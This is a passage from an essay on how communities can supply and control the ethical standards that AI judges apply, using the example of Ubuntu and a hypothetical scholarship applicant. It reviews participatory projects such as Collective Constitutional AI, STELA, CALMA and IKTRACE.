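He proposes that developers should be free to adjust a model to their own community, that its values should come from the communities that will use it and needn't be written as commandments, and that all this should be affordable. One of his examples is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili text so that it could answer questions about health and farming in East Africa. He recommends LoRA, an inexpensive method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small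 add-on. A community could keep several add-ons, and a controller would choose among them according to the situation.

This would weaken the companies' control, but who would speak for the community? Varshney acknowledges that critics of Hindu society point to the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify attacks on Muslims. A Dalit student might well prefer an outside interpreter to one trained by the local elite.

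Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, is more concerned with the gradual loss of ideas. Mollema uses "generative hermeneutical erasure" to describe models suppressing differences between cultures' concepts until people lose some of their own ways of making sense of life. The main example comes from the Akan of Ghana, for whom *okra* is what gives life to the body and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children. ChatGPT didn't use the Akan concepts, although models can define them on request.

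Mollema doesn't think a model should answer everyone in Akan terms. Mollema also considers the objection that cultures share a great deal, for example that people everywhere take an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that the shared ideas are safe because they are common, but the rare ones are at risk.

This is weak evidence of erasure. A Ghanaian doctor asked the same questions in English, without any mention of the Akan, might also answer with biology. Mollema hasn't measured whether anyone in Ghana uses the concepts less because of AI, and calls the example hypothetical. A judge could do more damage than a chatbot, though, because it can penalise an idea as well as leave it out. If students in Accra lost marks for "unsupported claims" whenever they mentioned ntoro, they would soon stop mentioning it.

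Outsiders such as Metz have long interpreted other people's traditions, but Etieyibo could criticise Metz in print, and Metz replied. Readers could also choose a different book, whereas switching to another company's model may not help much if both models learned from the same texts.

### Advice and binding decisions

Suppose a philosophy student asks a model to comment on an essay about Onyx "by Metz's theory". The model doesn't need to practise Ubuntu, since the student wants a detached statement and can check it against Metz's book. If the rubric is too crude, the student can argue with the comments and the teacher can ignore them. The replies to the first two objections succeed for this use.

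The third objection is harder to answer because millions of students might get similar comments. It helps if the judge names the account it is using and notes that others exist. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends that tests of AI systems state their value choices openly and not assume that everyone agrees. This openness makes a bad reading easier to challenge, but the company still decides which reading people see first.

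Suppose a scholarship fund rejects any applicant whose plans score below 6 "by Ubuntu", and Onyx gets a 5. An accurate report of Metz's theory is no longer enough. Onyx needs to be able to explain what the form left out, and somebody has to be accountable for mistakes. Naidoo's point that a chatbot can't be accountable as a person therefore matters here, though it didn't for the essay. Naidoo also warns of "relational apartheid", in which people with fewer resources increasingly deal with machines while others deal with people. Onyx would have good reason to complain if applicants to richer funds still met a panel.

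One could reply that human outsiders often make binding decisions about traditions, but the Ellis case shows how cautious they can be. The judges accepted that tikanga was the first law of New Zealand and that courts may have to take it into account. But according to Snelgar (2024), the majority also said that courts must take care not to impair tikanga as a system in its own right. Law firm Russell McVeagh's *Supreme Court considers place of tikanga in the law* reports Justice Williams's view that courts have neither the mandate nor the expertise to "declare" tikanga in the way they declare the common law.

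Williams is himself Māori, so the limit he described concerns a judge's mandate as well as a judge's knowledge. A better model might acquire the expertise, but training would not give it a mandate. The court at least had the power under New Zealand law to rule on the appeal. The scholarship fund has the right to give away its own money, but nobody has authorised its model to decide what Ubuntu requires of Onyx.

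Onyx and the neighbours could agree to accept whatever the model decides, which would give it some authority over them. But they would have skipped trying to reach agreement among themselves, which Metz's theory requires. The model could be more useful if it listed what each side owes the other and they then argued about the list.

Even if a fund calls its model's scores advisory, they are binding in practice when one employee has 900 applications to read by Friday and follows the score every time. The fund could check whether this is happening by counting how often its staff overrule the model and how often an applicant's explanation changes the result.

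## How communities can supply the standard

The scholarship fund could ask people who live by Ubuntu to write the standard that its model applies. Participatory elicitation means getting a standard's content from the people who live by it, while leaving them some control. Without that control, a company could collect people's views and still interpret their tradition however it liked.

No published project appears to have produced a judge for any of the four traditions this way. Researchers have used similar methods to write rules for chatbots, choose criteria for a history tutor and design tools for teachers. These projects show where relational content can get lost as a community's discussions are turned into scores.

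### Choosing who takes part

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which 1,002 American adults helped write principles for a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably did little harm in the United States, but in a Zulu village or an Anishnaabe community it might exclude the elders who know the tradition best.

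A representative sample suits rules that will apply to everyone, but for Ubuntu it would bring back the problem with surveys, since many South Africans don't live by Ubuntu. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, instead held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They chose groups that had a history of marginalisation and that they could recruit. But populations this large don't share one ethical tradition either.

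Inviting people to speak for Ubuntu involves taking sides. Yilma questions the common assumption that Ubuntu is a pan-African ethical system, so an organiser who invited Ghanaians as well as South Africans would be making a contested choice. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) discusses an argument by Mensah and van Wynsberghe that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu may reproduce marginalisation. If an organiser asks a village for its recognised authorities and the village sends six older men, those men's interpretation becomes the rubric. This is an example of elite capture, in which a few well-placed people gain control of something meant for the whole group.

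It can also happen unintentionally. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that the official languages of formerly colonised countries often belong to an educated elite, and that internet access favours men, city dwellers and people with higher incomes. An online workshop in English would therefore probably miss Onyx's grandmother.

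### Principles, stories, cases and corrections

Organisers can ask people for general principles. Huang and colleagues used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Principles are easy to collect this way, but a principle such as "AI should be respectful" doesn't help much with Onyx.

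Another approach is to ask people about choices they have made. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask about a time they had acted on it and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" listing those things. A neighbour's card about Onyx might include "who will be left with the work" and "whether Onyx's mother knows". A card can therefore preserve attention to particular people, but it describes how one person chooses, so it may leave out a duty the neighbours have together.

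In STELA, participants read sample conversations with a chatbot, rated each answer on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate", and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes. The researchers chose ambiguous examples to find out where people drew the line between appropriate and inappropriate answers.

People can also correct a model's answers. In *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), MIT students and professionals from India chatted freely with a model acting as a history tutor, then labeled the values they noticed in its answers. The researchers trained participants on examples from an unrelated subject to avoid suggesting labels. The students' labels for one paragraph about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" to "racially biased". This approach seems promising for finding errors of omission, which the judges in JuICE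 were especially likely to miss.

As with Indigenous Australians, a "yes" may not mean agreement. Khosa (2026), in *Africa must build its own AI future*, reports a talk by Mpho Primus, a computational linguist at the University of Johannesburg. Primus said that in several South African languages "yes" can express agreement, politeness or a wish to end the conversation. A tally of "agree" votes would count all three as agreement. Asking "What would you change in this reply?" would make a polite yes easier to recognise.

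### What happens to disagreement

Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. They used the result, which they call *group-aware consensus*, to choose statements instead of simply taking the most popular ones.

Suppose a group of 900 people and a group of 100 vote on the statement "Young people should put their community first." If 90% of the large group and 30% of the small group agree, the statement has 84% support overall, but its group-aware consensus is only 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. The actual cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

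*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair. A small group can block a statement that most people like, but it can't get its own statement included. If 95% of the small group but only 20% of the large one thinks a family should consult its elders, the statement scores 0.19 and is dropped. A tradition that few participants share would lose most of its distinctive content this way. Its members might not even form a separate group, since the software groups people by their votes, not their tradition.

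*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* argues for a *moral graph* over voting or averaging. It argues that an average loses people's knowledge of which values matter in their different circumstances, and holds back those who have learned most. In a moral graph, arrows between values cards point from a less wise value to a wiser one for a particular context. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person had become wiser. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

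The graph preserves context much better than a list of popular principles. It can also give weight to experience: a value contributed by a woman who had considered having an abortion rose towards the top of the graph's ranking, although it would have slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. But an arrow between two values still needs a majority, and the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. If GPT-4 wrote about a daughter who stops deferring to her elders and starts to "balance" their wishes with her own, American participants might well call that wiser, while a Confucian might not. The graph also leaves out conflicts that participants couldn't resolve (about 4% of the total), which might be the most important ones for a relational tradition to record.

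Soni and colleagues recommend discussion instead of majority voting or automatic grouping, and their results support this. Software that merged matching labels would have reported agreement between the Indian professionals and the MIT students, because both groups used the label "bias". But the professionals emphasised religious and colonial bias, while the students were more concerned with race and cultural framing.

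### Nine neighbours discuss the sacrifice reply

Suppose Onyx's project is a village well, and nine neighbours meet to decide whether the sacrifice reply, "Onyx should stay", is a good answer by Ubuntu. Five approve, three only because nobody else can run the pump and two because they think a member should always put the group first. Four disapprove. Three of them say the neighbours should help Onyx to study, and the fourth, Onyx's aunt, says the committee is keeping Onyx only because nobody else wants the work.

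A month later, a cousin learns to run the pump. The three neighbours who were worried about it no longer want Onyx to stay, so seven of the nine now reject the reply. A judge could have received the result of the first meeting in three forms:

| What the judge receives | Verdict at first | Verdict once the cousin can run the pump | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority vote | Approve | Approve | All the reasons, including the condition about the pump |
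| Three rubrics: keep the pump running, put the group first, help Onyx to study | Two approve, one rejects | One approves, two reject | How many people support each rubric, and the aunt's complaint |
| A record of everyone's reasons | Five approve, three of them conditionally | Seven reject | A ready-made score, and the speakers' privacy |

Averaging marks out of 10 wouldn't help, because it would lose the reasons too and could produce a middling score that no neighbour gave.

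Voting on statements separately can also break up an agreement. Suppose the neighbours would all accept a deal in which Onyx trains the cousin and they pay the cousin's wages. In separate votes, "Onyx must train a replacement" might pass and "We must pay the replacement" might fail. Onyx would then have a duty to the neighbours, who would have none in return. Under Metz's theory, the sacrifice reply has the same fault. Something similar could happen with Huang and colleagues' method, because they selected principles independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

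The record of reasons is the most useful starting point, because an organiser can work out the vote and the rubrics from it but can't recover the reasons from a vote. A serious drawback is that everyone in the village would know who had complained about the committee, even if the record left out the aunt's name.

### Turning people's words into a working standard

Huang and colleagues removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275. They merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that...". They set the cutoff to give the public's constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They tried to change the wording as little as possible, but the published procedure has no step in which participants approved the final text.

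They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. A model could achieve a lower bias score while ignoring most of what the participants wrote.

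In STELA, the researchers turned the discussions into rules, had experts on the communities review them, and compared them with three sets of rules written by AI developers or taken from expert sources. CALMA produced criteria with definitions and examples from real conversations. Soni and colleagues suggest using these criteria to build LLM judges, but their pilot ended before that step.

Several newer projects work mainly outside the United States. *LKValues* (2026) used a survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English to create a test and training data for Sri Lankan values. It covers what people consider appropriate or respectful in particular situations, which is closer to relational ethics than a question about divorce is. But a standard for a whole country can easily hide disagreements between its communities.

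The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reviews the organisation's work in 2025. Its Global Dialogues collected views about AI from more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, and combined them in a way meant to capture minority concerns as well as majority views. Its project in India, Samiksha, paid workers to write and evaluate questions about health, farming, education and law. Samiksha has more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations. The workers judged qualities such as accuracy, safety and local relevance. These qualities matter, but they don't show whether an answer respects a person's obligations to others, such as a farmer's obligations to a brother.

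CAB-Igbo, which Uzor and colleagues built from knowledge verified by the Igbo community, also tests cultural knowledge. None of these projects measured how faithfully a model judges by a named relational ethic.

### What teachers in Hawaiʻi designed and rejected

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which teaches in Hawaiian. Each educator attended one workshop, where they discussed how they used AI, looked at real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, and sketched tools for auditing AI for harmful or misleading outputs.

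One of the outputs was a maths puzzle about picking pineapples. Most of the teachers found it offensive, because pineapple plantations were part of Hawaiʻi's colonisation, and some would have preferred the puzzle to use taro. But some teachers in the second workshop saw no bias in it. Participants in that workshop also hadn't heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't tell that the AI-generated picture of one was wrong. If every teacher's vote counted equally, those who couldn't see an error might outvote those who could.

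Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to people with close ties to the culture and letting newcomers start with easier tasks. This makes sense for bamboo stamps but is riskier for ethical questions, because people could use their standing as experts to silence others.

The teachers proposed three kinds of tool. The first would trace a source's genealogy, showing who wrote it and who taught the author. Hawaiian stories and proverbs have more than one interpretation, and one of the teachers wouldn't trust an interpretation without knowing who the author's *kumu*, or teacher, was. STELA, by contrast, had participants identify themselves with two letters. Anonymity protected them, but it also removed the information this teacher would need.

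Another tool would show which perspectives an answer included and omitted. Zhao and colleagues warn that presenting a false colonial history as just another perspective would play down the harm. Anyone who records disagreement about a tradition must similarly decide which views belong to the tradition's own debate. The third tool would flag problems, partly so that pupils could learn to find them.

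The researchers combined these ideas into a design for a browser extension with a shared database of reports, which would stay on local computers, but they didn't build a working system. They had originally planned a general-purpose auditing tool. The teachers at the workshops didn't vote against that tool, but what they said convinced the researchers that it could misrepresent knowledge that depends on local relationships and trust, so the researchers dropped it.

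Some immersion teachers were also reluctant to put their materials online, where hostile readers might misuse them. Few participants wanted to help technology companies improve their models in general. They cared more about whether a particular lesson suited their pupils, or whether to use AI at all.

Workshop participants disagreed about who should control an auditing system. Those in one workshop wanted state education officials to oversee it, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third were interested in letting each school decide. Saying that the community should control the system therefore doesn't answer the hardest question, which is who in particular should control it. The participants were also all educators who had volunteered, and no pupils, administrators or cultural practitioners took part.

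### Experts who check on a community's behalf

*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) involved a community in writing the categories but not yet in checking the results. IKTRACE is software that finds references to Indigenous knowledge in research papers and reports. Researchers and Inuit partners developed its nine categories together, starting at a workshop about muskoxen in Cambridge Bay, in the Canadian Arctic, in January 2024 and continuing by phone and video until December 2025. The Inuit partners defined terms within their own system of knowledge. They also wanted people to get proper credit for their language, for example when an elder develops a new word in the endangered dialect Inuinnaqtun.

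The software searched 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic. One part of it found names and terms. An expert who works closely with Indigenous communities reviewed a fifth of these and accepted about 95% of the ones reviewed. Three academics with similar ties checked 105 passages that another part had sorted by meaning. They thought that 65% were in the right category and that 78% would be useful to communities.

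The 78% is an estimate by academics of what the communities they work with would find useful. Each academic checked a different set of 35 passages, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed with one another. Azin and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have community members check the results next.

In Hawaiʻi, people from the schools examined the outputs themselves, but the project produced a design rather than working software. IKTRACE is working software, but so far only experts have vouched for it. Even perfect validation would show only that IKTRACE can find and sort references to Indigenous knowledge, not that a model could judge by Inuit ethics.

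### Who can change or withdraw the standard

Azin and colleagues follow the CARE Principles for Indigenous data governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed in 2019. CARE stands for Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics. Roughly, Indigenous communities should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. People who work with the data should be accountable to those communities and put the communities' rights and wellbeing first.

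The name of the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance does not refer to care ethics. A database of caribou numbers could follow all four principles without containing any moral theory, while if the author of a rubric based on Tronto's care ethics took examples from Inuit families without permission, the rubric could violate them.

First Nations in Canada also use OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Azin and colleagues give examples of communities enforcing such principles. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for its language data. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data.

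A community could likewise let one scholarship fund use its rubric for a year, review disputed grades, and then revise or withdraw the rubric. Withdrawal would be much harder if a developer had trained a model on the judge's scores, because deleting the rubric wouldn't remove what the model had learned. The community would therefore need an agreement from the start that covered the scores and any training.

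Individuals also need some control. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) recommends treating information about a user's community as a revisable starting point that shouldn't override the values the user expresses. Onyx may have grown up with Ubuntu and rejected it. The neighbours can explain what Ubuntu requires, but that doesn't entitle them to make Onyx's scholarship depend on it.

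### The Ubuntu AI Scorecard and the 6-Pack of Care

*Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (Primus, 2026) describes the Ubuntu AI Framework and a companion Scorecard, which grew out of a gathering of researchers, artists, technologists and civil society groups. The full publications were still forthcoming in February 2026, though the names could suggest ready-made standards for judges.

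The Scorecard assesses partnerships and purchases on ownership, skills, control of data, governance, and social and economic effects. A government could use it to ask whether a foreign company will train local staff. These questions about who benefits from AI are important, but they don't concern the content of a model's answers. A locally owned model could do well on the Scorecard and still give the sacrifice reply 9 out of 10. Neither Primus's article nor Khosa's report of the talk mentions a test on a model.

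Civic AI is a project by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green at Oxford. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out its six principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. The first four are Tronto's elements of care. Solidarity involves people caring together, and symbiosis means keeping AI systems local and limited. The institute calls the project an invitation rather than a finished framework, and its *Civic AI Conference* describes a March 2026 summit held partly to develop the project further.

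The project's main example is a policy on scam advertisements that impersonate people. According to Tang (2026), citizens in Taiwan discussed how to deal with these advertisements, and 85% endorsed the main recommendations. Such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. This is encouraging evidence that public discussion can produce enforceable rules, though it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the discussion. The example also doesn't test whether a model can judge by care ethics.

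Civic AI also proposes a measure for each principle, such as which affected groups are missing from the record (attentiveness) and whether a system could shut down or hand over its work without anyone losing their rights (symbiosis). The project reports no results from applying these measures to a model, but they could help a community oversee a judge. For example, the neighbours could ask whether anyone had consulted the people who drink from the well, and what would happen to pending applications if the neighbours withdrew their rubric.

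Civic AI argues that communities should write their own evaluations because people should have a say in decisions that affect their lives, whether or not this improves the results. A fund therefore couldn't justify excluding Onyx's neighbours merely by showing that a philosopher had written a better rubric.

### What taking part costs

This work takes people's time, and organisers don't always pay them for it. STELA paid $75 an hour, and at that rate a two-hour meeting of the nine neighbours would cost $1,350, which many funds could afford. The work afterwards is harder to fund. The Hawaiian design would need people to record who taught whom, check reports and settle disagreements for as long as anyone used it. Zhao and colleagues warn that this work could fall disproportionately on marginalised members of the community. In a small community, the same two or three elders might get every difficult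 question.

Discussion also takes preparation. Early in CALMA's pilot, some participants used labels such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe the parts of an answer rather than its values. The labels improved after the researchers changed the training. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that group discussions can reproduce inequalities and exclude people with less power. They suggest smaller sessions, or bringing in advocates for marginalised views. Onyx's aunt might speak more freely if nobody from the committee were in the room.

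When knowledge is protected, the examples that would help a judge most may be ones a community can't share. To teach a judge why a reply misuses a ceremony, someone might have to describe the ceremony. IKTRACE avoids this by using only published documents, so it leaves out sacred and undocumented knowledge. A rubric could instead tell the judge to stop and refer the question to a named person, which would protect the knowledge but give that person more work.

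Finally, people can consent to a project without getting any control over it. The neighbours might sign a form, spend an evening discussing Onyx and receive a fair payment. But if the fund then rewrites their reasons as "values community" and keeps the rubric for ten years, the fund still decides what the standard means, even though the neighbours supplied material for it.
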